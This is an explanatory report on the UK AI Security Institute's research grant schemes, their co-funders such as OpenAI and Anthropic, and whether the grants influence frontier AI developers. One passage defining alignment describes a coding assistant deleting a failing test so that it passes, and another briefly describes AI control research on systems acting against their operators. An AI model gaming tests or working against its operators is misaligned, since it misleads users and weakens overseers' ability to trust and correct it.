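# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and their influence on AI safety research

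## The institute, its grant programmes and the idea of soft influence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It measures what advanced AI systems can do, tests new models for dangerous abilities and develops safeguards. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. On GOV.UK, AISI gives its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". On its own website it goes further, saying it works with researchers, companies and other governments "to affect how AI is developed".

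Since 2024 AISI has also funded outside researchers, mostly at universities and nonprofits, to work on AI safety. The systems that worry it most come from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is hard to establish whether the university research AISI funds changes anything inside those companies, and AISI cannot order them to consider the research.

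### An institute without legal powers

Until the summer of 2026, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July, the government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still names DSIT as its parent. The move puts AISI nearer the centre of government but gives it no authority over companies.

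AISI sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had tested over 30 models and that it works with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest mitigations. AISI cannot require companies to follow its suggestions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

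The autumn of 2026 showed how fragile the arrangement can be. In September, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name all of them. Grants are less exposed to this problem because university teams can experiment on models that anyone may download, but those teams may never work with the systems they most want to influence.

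The government once promised MPs that it would bind the makers of the most powerful models by law and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even then, the stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. No such law exists. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The business committee made a similar demand in November, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Its proposed regulator would be separate from AISI and could pause risky training and block deployment, while AISI would supply the evidence.

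Ministers have so far stopped short of this. In October they promised to consider stronger protections through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package put no obligation on AI developers and had no timetable. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A British statute might reach less far than its supporters hope, because most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States or China, as the business committee noted.

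### Three grant programmes

AISI funds outside researchers partly because its own staff think the science is behind. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that progress on safety was too slow for the pace of AI, and that every existing technical approach still had conceptual or experimental milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it. AISI made a similar assessment in a letter to Burnham in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter said that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

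The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant schemes. The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on protecting services and infrastructure that use AI. The Challenge Fund supports research on open questions in AI safety and security, such as how to stop attackers getting round a model's safeguards. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund to which companies, philanthropies and other public bodies contribute. The dates and sizes below come from AISI's *Grants* page and, for the Alignment Project's launch, from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A dash marks a figure missing from the grants page.

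| Programme | Launch | Sum announced | Size of each grant | Awards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Seoul AI Summit, May 2024 | – | – | 20 | Closed to applicants |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | – | £50,000 to £200,000 | – | Call for applications still on AISI's website |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | Over £15 million at launch; later about £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | First round awarded; planned second round not going ahead |

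These sums are small next to AISI's other funding. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The whole Alignment Project amounts to less than a quarter of that, and part of its money comes from other funders.

None of the schemes pays a frontier developer to behave differently. The Challenge Fund accepts only academic institutions and nonprofits. Developers are involved as backers, however, and Anthropic was among those backing the Alignment Project from its launch.

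### Four terms

*Soft influence* means changing what others do through money, expertise, reputation or persuasion, without legal compulsion. If AISI publishes a better test for hacking ability and a developer adopts it because the test is good, that is soft influence, whereas a law requiring the test would be regulation.

*Alignment* means making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, including when those systems are too capable for people to check easily. If a user asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant fixes the program, even if deleting the test would be quicker and nobody would notice.

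*Systemic AI safety* concerns the effects of AI on the institutions and systems that depend on it, such as banks, hospitals and power grids. If every bank takes trading advice from the same model, one mistake can hit all of them at once, even though the model is no worse than when a single bank used it. A systemic safety project may therefore do all its good at a hospital or a power company, and it would be unfair to call it a failure because no AI developer noticed it.

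*Additionality* is the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. If a professor would have published the same paper with research council money, the grant has no additionality. A grant that only brings the paper out a year sooner has an additionality of one year. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a sensible requirement, but applicants want the money, so their word alone cannot establish that they meet it.

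### From a grant to a developer

The hopeful account of the grants has six steps. Each could fail, and each would leave its own kind of evidence if it worked.

1. *A funder pays.* The evidence is signed agreements and actual payments, which can lag well behind a ministerial announcement. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, so its accounts should show what work AISI bought. Some of the Alignment Project's support is not cash at all: Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and a credit does nothing until a team uses it.

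2. *Somebody writes the agenda.* AISI publishes "problem books" and research statements that describe the work it would like to fund. To show that these steer anyone, one would want to find a topic that AISI listed first and researchers took up afterwards. If AISI's list mostly repeats what the developers' own safety teams already publish, the influence is running from the companies to the government.

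3. *AISI and its partners choose projects.* A list of winners is the minimum, and a comparison with the rejected proposals would say more. In the Challenge Fund each shortlisted applicant works with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helps to refine the proposal, typically for about two weeks. Setting the first expression of interest beside the final application would show what the sponsor changed.

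4. *Results appear.* Here one looks for papers, code, data or informative failures that credit the grant. Additionality matters most at this step, and the best evidence on it would come from the applicants whom AISI turned down: did they do the work anyway?

5. *A developer learns of the results.* Traces include a citation in a developer's paper or in a system card (the safety document that a company publishes with a new model), a joint experiment, or a job offer to the researcher. A personal connection is weaker evidence. The Alignment Project's advisory board, for instance, included a Google DeepMind research scientist, Sydney Levine, at its launch. Her seat is a channel through which a finding could travel, and it would take something more to show that one had.

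6. *The developer changes a method or a decision.* This needs a before and an after: a training technique, a monitoring tool or a release date that differs once the result is out, and some reason to think the result made the difference. Companies settle most of these things in private, and several teams may reach the same idea at once, so a public acknowledgement from the developer is about as good as the evidence is likely to get.

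Soft influence will probably work better on developers' techniques than on their release dates, though this is a prediction from incentives and could be wrong. When the government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust. If so, developers have a commercial reason to adopt techniques that make models more dependable, even without a law. But commercial pressure works against holding back a finished model. Irving wrote that most people at the labs mean well but that market forces constantly push them towards speed over caution, and a university paper does not remove that pressure.

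Grant-funded research can also reach developers by a shorter route, through AISI itself. The institute tells Challenge Fund applicants that it may use their research in its own model testing and in technical advice on policy. A grantee's method could then reach a developer through an AISI evaluation without anyone at the company reading the paper. This could make the grants more influential, but it also makes their influence harder to judge, because AISI's staff test models and suggest fixes with or without grantees. If a company patches a weakness after an AISI test, crediting the grants requires showing that the test used something a grantee made.

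Most projects are unlikely to change what an AI developer does. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 50% chance of producing a useful result, a developer then has a 50% chance of hearing about it, and a developer who hears about it has a 50% chance of acting on it. The project would have a one in eight chance of changing anything, and 60 independent projects would produce seven or eight changes on average. Real projects are not independent, and nobody knows the true odds. But a fund can work even if many of its grants have no visible effect on any company, so a few well-documented cases of influence would be more useful than an average across all grants.

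### The rival account

On another reading, the grants change who works on AI safety and which problems they pick, but the results have little effect on what developers do. For example, a mathematician who had never thought about AI might take a grant and spend two years on alignment, or a department might hire a lecturer in the subject.

Much of what the funders have said supports this. The government said at the launch that the Alignment Project would "expand the global field" of alignment research. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic backer, hoped it would attract "brilliant minds from other fields". The cloud credits were for experiments larger than academics can usually afford. The Challenge Fund's stated aims are similar: good research on AISI's priorities, novel projects, and closer ties between AISI and academia. In these statements, none of the funders mentions changing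 what a company does.

This account needs a different kind of evidence, namely people who had not worked on safety before the grant and stayed in the field after it ended, topics that grew faster where the money went than elsewhere, and new posts, courses and doctoral students. Additionality matters here too, because the field does not grow when a safety researcher switches funders, and only appears to grow when a department relabels its existing work as alignment.

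Both accounts can be partly true, even of a single grant. A doctoral student might learn a technique on an AISI project, publish a thesis that no company reads, and then take a job at a developer and use the technique there. The grant would then have influenced the company, though some years late and in a way that citation counts would miss. The delay is a problem for both accounts, given Irving's worry that safety research was already too slow.

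## The Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, six months after the government founded AISI, then technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the institute to award in grants, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The grants were for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyber attacks, and Donelan said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects.

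In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), a notice from the same day, the AI Safety Institute said it expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite "more substantial proposals". So it meant to use the first grants partly to find out where larger sums should go.

Labour came to power that July and kept the scheme and its £8.5 million total. Applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, and the rest would become available "in due course" as AISI launched further phases.

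AISI ran the competition with two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mostly funds businesses. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, required each project to have a leader in the UK but allowed up to 30% of the money to go to partners abroad. Grantees kept the rights to their work but had to publish what they learned and release any software under an open source licence, so a frontier developer may use that software without asking AISI.

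In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI-generated misinformation to illustrate which projects it would fund. It would not fund further training to make a model's answers more accurate, but it would fund a project to help people trust genuine content even when AI output is often unreliable. It also wanted applicants to focus on the next two to five years.

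More than 300 groups applied, and over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed those 82. AISI then chose 20, which it announced in *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each received a seed grant of up to £200,000 for about a year's work.

AISI and the research councils had reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lottery, which some funders do because reviewers cannot reliably rank proposals of similar quality. A lottery would also have provided a good comparison group for measuring what the grants added, since only chance would have separated the losers from the winners. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the awards.

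### The second phase that did not come

Twenty grants at the £200,000 ceiling would total £4 million, the full budget for the first phase. AISI did not publish individual amounts, so the true total may be lower. That leaves at least £4.5 million of the promised £8.5 million, and there appears to be no public record of what the government did with it. AISI seems never to have opened a second call, and its grants page does not mention another phase.

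Perhaps the money went into the Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in March 2025 with £5 million. The two sums are close, and both schemes cover infrastructure resilience. But the government called the Challenge Fund's money "fresh funding" and did not present it as a continuation of the earlier scheme.

Another possibility is that AISI's priorities changed. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit" that its new name reflected. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, the renaming put the concerns of civil society outside AISI's scope. The first phase funded training for trade unionists and studies of wearable gadgets, which do seem to fit the old remit better. But AISI announced the 20 winners under its new name, so the change did not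 stop the first phase, and neither source connects it with the missing second phase.

The gap matters because AISI had told applicants that the main criteria for success in phase one included "identifying promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". Grantees may well have found promising directions, but AISI does not appear to have made the larger grants. A team with a good pilot could apply to the Challenge Fund instead if it worked at a university or nonprofit, but Newton's Tree, a company that won a grant for work on AI in hospitals, could not.

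### The 20 projects

Universities lead 17 of the projects. The other three lead organisations are Newton's Tree, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In May 2024 the government named the Turing Institute as a partner in running the scheme, but by October the only partners were EPSRC and Innovate UK.

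AISI listed seven themes but did not assign projects to them. The table below groups the projects by theme based on their titles, so one or two may belong elsewhere. The last column is a judgement about who could use the results first.

| Theme | Projects | What they study | Likely first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors | 7 | Clinical language models, investment advice, court decisions, artificial training data for driverless vehicles, hazardous workplaces, AI incidents, accountability | Hospitals, banks, courts, vehicle makers, regulators |
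| Workers and public services | 3 | Operators' skills, workplace training, AI in the public sector | Employers, unions, councils |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | Agents that operate computers, agents in telecom networks, private use of models | Cloud and network operators, model developers |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information after attacks, tools for judging reliability | Government, media regulators, the public |
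| Privacy | 2 | Working out where a photograph was taken, AI in wearable devices | Privacy regulators, device makers |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Cooperation and competition among agents | Model developers, market regulators |
| AI decision-making | 1 | Choices with no single best answer | Model developers |

On this count, model developers are an obvious early user for about six projects out of 20.

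Many of the topics resemble AISI's suggestions. Its examples for applicants included collusion between AI agents, sharing information about AI incidents and using AI in legal decisions, and the winning projects cover all three. AISI's agenda may have steered the researchers, or they may already have been interested in these subjects and described them in AISI's terms.

The best-documented result comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research group at the Turing Institute. The group studied how AI-made falsehoods spread after a terrorist attack, a riot or a military strike, when people want facts and few are available. Sam Stockwell (2025), one of the project's leaders, confirmed that AISI was funding the work in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. He said the coming report would cover the June 2025 conflict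 between Israel and Iran.

The researchers found that AI-driven information threats accompanied at least 15 major crises around the world between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. This is good evidence that the problem recurs, but much weaker evidence of how much harm AI did, because false rumours followed attacks long before deepfakes existed.

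Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, labelled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, and the false claim drew two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. Grok also labelled a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as real.

In a report published in February 2026, the researchers argued that the government's existing crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of AI-driven falsehoods, and they asked for a dedicated plan (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They also wanted the communications regulator, Ofcom, to examine AI's role after major incidents, and chatbots to warn users that answers about an unfolding event may be wrong. In May, Stockwell (2026) made the case to readers of the security magazine Intersec in *Riot Starter*.

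Most of this serves ministers, the police and Ofcom. Only the warning message would require a chatbot company to change its product, and CETaS can do no more than recommend it. It is also unclear whether the research would have happened without the grant, since CETaS exists to study what new technologies mean for British security and might have found other funding.

It can be hard to tie a paper to a grant. One example is *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity*, a project shared between Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila. The project seems to correspond to the tools that AISI wanted for helping people judge whether content is reliable. In September 2025, during the grant period, *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2025) presented data on the structure of the web for predicting how credible a source is. Data of this kind typically records which sites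 link to which, because a site's neighbours may offer clues to its quality. All three leaders of the grant project co-wrote the paper, and its subject fits the grant. This does not prove that AISI funded the work, however, since several co-authors work at Mila and could have had other funding. If the method is sound, search engines and fact-checkers could use it without help from a frontier developer.

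Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London won a grant for C3Infer, a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference, the process by which a trained model answers a request. Normally the user must trust whoever runs the computer, who could in principle read the request or swap the model for another. Confidential computing uses hardware protection to keep data unreadable to the computer's owner during processing. Compartments limit the damage if an attacker breaks into one part of the system, and certification gives the user some proof of what ran. A hospital could then send patient records to a model in someone else's data centre with less risk. Similar protection can stop a data centre's operator from copying a developer's valuable model, which makes C3Infer one of the likelier projects to interest a company.

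Two projects are aimed at the authorities that deal with accidents. The science centre at HSE, the regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard environments with a partner, Emlyn Square, so HSE's own inspectors could readily use the results. At the University of Nottingham, Carl Macrae is designing processes for investigating and learning from incidents that involve AI. It is less clear who would use these processes, because the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The government might have to create an organisation to put them into practice.

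*AI and Hard Choices*, a project by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, is the outlier. Chang is a philosopher known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose a student cannot choose between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year in law would settle the choice, but for most people it would not.

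A machine that gives every option a single score cannot represent parity. If law and music both score 70, a tiny improvement to law raises it to 70.1, and the machine chooses law every time with no sign that the decision was difficult. A system that could recognise parity might ask a person instead. Developers are best placed to build one, which makes the project an exception in a scheme that mostly did not try to change the models themselves.

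### Whether buyers and regulators can move developers

Research on the places where people use AI has little direct influence on developers, because they sell much the same model to many customers. If a study finds that nurses accept an assistant's summaries without checking them, the hospital has to change how its staff work, and the developer may never hear about it. By excluding research on the models themselves, AISI also excluded most of the work that a developer's engineers would look for.

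Hospitals, banks and regulators have powers that AISI lacks. A hospital can refuse to buy a product, and HSE can prosecute an employer who endangers workers, whatever software the employer was using. AISI told applicants to the Systemic Safety Grants that it wanted governments and others to adopt their tools quickly, so it had these users in mind from the start. If enough of these users ask for the same protection, developers have a commercial reason to provide it.

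How well this works depends partly on who sells to whom. A hospital might buy a clinical assistant from a small supplier that built it on a frontier developer's model. If the hospital requires a record of every suggestion the assistant makes, the supplier can add that without the developer's help. A requirement reaches the developer only when the supplier cannot meet it alone, such as notice before an update changes how the model behaves, or evidence about how the developer tested it. Grantees who hope to influence developers should probably help buyers write requirements that suppliers cannot meet alone.

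Even then, British hospitals are a small part of a world market, and a developer could decide that their business is not worth the trouble. Regulators have more leverage because they can bind every firm in a sector at once. On the whole, the reply seems right about some safeguards but weak on the most dangerous capabilities. A bank can demand reliable answers and data protection, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone else plan an attack.

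### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund shifted AISI's funding toward research on AI models themselves. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund had a budget of £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum or 100 at the £50,000 minimum. Researchers abroad could apply without a British project leader.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* covers the fund's four priority areas. The first is safeguards, the protections that stop people from using a model to do harm. Researchers in this area look for weak points and ways to strengthen them. The second is control, which means watching and restricting an AI system closely enough that it cannot do serious damage even if it acts against its operators' wishes. The third is alignment, and the fourth is the resilience of systems and infrastructure,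 which was also the subject of the Systemic Safety Grants.

The first three areas concern the models or how developers run them, so developers would have an obvious use for good results. For example, any developer with a public chatbot could use a better way of detecting misuse. On safeguards, though, grantees would be joining work that AISI's staff already do with the companies. Beaumont wrote that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that AISI's collaboration with developers had led to concrete fixes. Outside researchers will find it hard to match that access, but they may do better on questions that are too slow or too speculative for a testing team with a release deadline.

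AISI's rule on additionality suits that division of labour, though the government's announcement made the rule sound softer by promising only to give *priority* to projects that met it. The rule can also conflict with another one, that proposals should show "clear pathways to impact". If a developer is waiting to use a project's results, it might well have paid for the project itself, while a project that nobody else would fund is more likely to be additional but may be a long way from use. AISI could look for work that several companies would benefit from but none wants to pay for alone, which might include methods for comparing the safety of rival models.

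AISI gave itself a larger part in choosing projects than it had in the Systemic Safety Grants. There, outside reviewers and a panel did the sorting before AISI made its choice. In the Challenge Fund, AISI's research sponsors help to shape the proposals as well. This should produce research that the institute can use, and it may discourage researchers whose ideas its staff find unpromising. (The Alignment Project has selection rules of its own.)

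Under the original terms in the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, AISI would normally pay at the end of a project, once it had approved a final report. This was hard on small organisations, because a small nonprofit may not be able to cover a researcher's salary for a year as a university can. By June 2025 AISI had received over a hundred applications and a good deal of feedback, and it switched to paying monthly. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* also announced clearer guidance on costs and a revised list of research priorities that matched AISI's own agenda more closely.

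The fund's original timetable was inconsistent. The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, by 28 May 2025. But the fund's terms allowed AISI up to 12 weeks to consider a first expression of interest and another 12 to decide on the full application, with time in between for rewriting. A team that applied on the first day could therefore have waited until the autumn for a decision. AISI later shortened the first stage to between two and four weeks and the second to four weeks.

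AISI appears to have published no list of winners and no results. Its website still carries the call for applications, but the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025. Officials last edited the notice on 27 October 2025 and recorded no award. This is weak evidence that AISI made none, because the notice seems hastily completed. For example, it lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date of the contract. In his review of 2025, Beaumont wrote that AISI's funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals, but he described no findings from them.

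The fund may have paid for dozens of projects that are now under way, or for very few. A year-long project that began in April 2026 would not finish until spring 2027, so the lack of results is less surprising than the lack of names. Other public funders routinely publish the title, holder and value of each grant, and an MP could ask the government for the same information in a written question.

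## Who pays for the Alignment Project and what the co-funders can influence

AISI paid for its first two schemes with public money. Outside backers help pay for the Alignment Project, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, build models that AISI tests. Their involvement could help grantees reach developers, but could also let developers influence grantees' work.

The fund grew from over £15 million at its launch to over £27 million by 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the new total and the first 60 grants at the close of the AI Impact Summit in India, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute put the increase at £12 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

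The £27 million total is uncertain. In February, ministers described the money as "available". In March, Narayan told Parliament that the fund was distributing "up to" that amount. AISI later claimed, on a web page titled *The Alignment Project*, to have awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. If that is right, the average award is about £450,000. It is also unclear whether the total includes Amazon's cloud credits, which universities cannot use to pay salaries.

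### Money, credits and investment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 16 backers, including itself, on the Alignment Project's website. Not all of them give cash. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions computing resources from Anthropic. AISI offers grantees API credits too, which pay for sending requests to a company's model over the internet. These may be Anthropic's contribution, but AISI has not said so.

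The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that universities and nonprofits would normally receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital from private investors in exchange for a share of the business. One of the project's backers, the Safe AI Fund, is a Silicon Valley venture firm, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. AISI does not appear to have announced any such investments.

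In the table, a dash marks something that the funders do not appear to have made public.

| Backer | What it is | Joined | What it gives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government institute | Launch | Grants, expert advice, management of the fund | – |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | UK public research funder | Launch | – | – |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | UK public agency for ambitious research | Launch | – | – |
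| Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Public safety body and the research charity that runs its grants | Launch | Grants to Canadian projects | Up to C$1 million |
| AWS | Cloud computing company | Launch | Computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | Launch | Computing resources | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | Launch | – | – |
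| Halcyon Futures | Nonprofit backer of AI safety ventures | Launch | – | – |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture firm | Launch | Probably investment | – |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | February 2026 | Cash | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | Technology company | February 2026 | Funding of some kind | – |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government institute | February 2026 | – | – |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for AI safety work | February 2026 | – | – |
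| Sympatico Ventures | Venture firm | February 2026 | Probably investment | – |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Nonprofit that manages donors' funds | February 2026 | Help with running OpenAI's grant | – |

Only three contributions are public, so British taxpayers' share of the fund cannot be calculated. Canada's C$1 million is worth about £0.5 million. The 12 backers with no published figure include AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Microsoft, Australia and the philanthropies. Together they supply about £16 million if the £27 million total includes AWS's credits, or about £21 million if it does not. Public money might pay for most of the fund or for less than half of it.

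Canada reserved its money for Canadian research (Davidson 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). It funded four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These grants total C$660,000, and extending all four would raise that to C$1.32 million, more than Canada pledged, so some projects will end after a year unless someone provides more money.

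OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) is the largest published sum. It is about a fifth of the fund and almost half of the money that arrived in February, and would pay for about 12 projects at the average award. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that Renaissance Philanthropy was supporting the grant's administration, but did not explain whether the money goes to AISI first or straight from Renaissance Philanthropy to the researchers. The route matters because whoever signs the funding agreement with a university can set its terms.

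Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not among the backers. Google DeepMind is linked to the UK AI Security Institute through a separate research agreement and through Sydney Levine's place on the fund's advisory board. Cohere, a Canadian developer, does not back the fund either, though it has signed cooperation agreements with the British and Canadian governments.

These absences allow a rough comparison. If OpenAI and Anthropic use grantees' work no more often than Google DeepMind does, paying into the fund probably doesn't make a company more likely to notice the research.

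### What the backers hope to gain

OpenAI explained its grant by arguing that developers are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It also described the grant as a kind of insurance, because if today's methods stop working on more capable systems, the field will need people who have spent years on other approaches.

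This is a good argument, and most people in AI safety would accept some version of it. It also suits OpenAI, which keeps the work closest to its products while outsiders get the theory. Outsiders might reasonably also want enough access to OpenAI's models to check whether its safety methods work. A grant does not provide that, though AISI's own testing partly does.

At the launch, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more general reason, saying it was urgent to understand how increasingly intelligent systems work. AWS also has a commercial interest, since researchers who learn to run experiments on its computers may later pay to keep doing so. The credits probably also cost AWS less than their face value.

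The British government is funding the project so that people will trust AI enough to use it, as its launch announcement made clear. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, has a similar outlook. BetaKit reported that he had pressed companies to adopt AI quickly, promised light regulation and decided against reviving the previous government's AI bill. Paying for research lets both governments do something about safety without passing a law.

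Canada also got a good deal on administration, because a British institute ran the international competition and the four projects came with computing and expert support. They brought CIFAR's AI safety programme to 16 projects, so a quarter of its projects now come through the Alignment Project. Canada contributed only about 2% of the fund and restricted that money to Canadian researchers, so the contribution gives it little say over what anyone else studies.

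Australia's gains are harder to identify because its contribution is unannounced and possibly secret. In *About us*, Australia's AI Safety Institute lists shaping AI development and international governance "in Australia's interests" as one of its goals. A small country with no frontier developer has few ways of doing that alone. Ayres and Charlton also announced in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* that the two countries had signed an agreement to cooperate more closely on AI safety. For a new institute, access to AISI's staff and contacts is probably worth more than any one research paper.

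### Did the funders choose the projects?

OpenAI said its grant did not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process". But under the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* rules for the 2025 round, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders other than the British government could also set their own terms and conditions.

Both statements can be true, since the rules allowed funders to score proposals and OpenAI says in effect that it did not. The dates support OpenAI's account. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, shortlisted teams had until 15 October to submit full proposals, and AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November. OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, three months after the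 last of those dates. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support.

This defence has two gaps. The timetable was a plan, and AISI did not announce the awards until the day after OpenAI's statement, so it may have finished scoring in November and waited for the extra money, or it may have run late. OpenAI could also have been discussing a contribution for months before it announced one. Neither possibility shows that OpenAI influenced anything, but the dates alone do not rule out influence.

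The money must have affected which projects went ahead, even if OpenAI never saw an application. At an average of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the fund ended up supporting 60. If AISI ranked the proposals and worked down the list, OpenAI's money only lowered the cut-off. If OpenAI or Renaissance Philanthropy chose projects from a pool of approved proposals, that would be a real influence on selection, though OpenAI's statement seems to rule this out. A list of the projects OpenAI's money supports would settle the matter. CIFAR has published such a list for Canada's money.

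AISI certainly scored applications too, because its staff assessed them at the first stage. It is less clear whether any co-funders did. CIFAR is the most likely, since it funded four Canadian projects under its own programme and someone had to choose them, but AISI could have chosen them and passed on the names. Any venture firm would have to judge a company before buying part of it, although that is an investment decision and not quite a score.

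Anthropic and AWS joined at the launch, so they had the right to score applications throughout the round. There appears to be no public evidence that either did, and neither has made a public statement like OpenAI's. AISI told applicants that "certain funders" might apply additional scoring methods, but did not name those funders. AISI should say whether either company scored applications.

Advisers can have conflicts of interest without giving any money. Zico Kolter, who has advised the fund since its launch, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero, which won one of the grants. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but it does not appear to have published what it found. The advisers' role is to guide the fund's direction, and there is no sign that either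 man scored applications.

### Credit, early access and the agenda

Critics could object that OpenAI bought a good reputation cheaply. In February, the government named OpenAI and Microsoft in its headline, though 14 other organisations also backed the fund. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy called the two companies' support "invaluable". DIGIT called the whole £27 million a rounding error next to spending on AI. It also noted that OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's grant was less than 0.001% of that valuation.

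Timing can add to the suspicion. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing may have been a coincidence, as companies plan these programmes well in advance. But a company with a reputation to repair has more reason to publicise its donations, and politicians who have praised a donor may find it awkward to regulate that company later.

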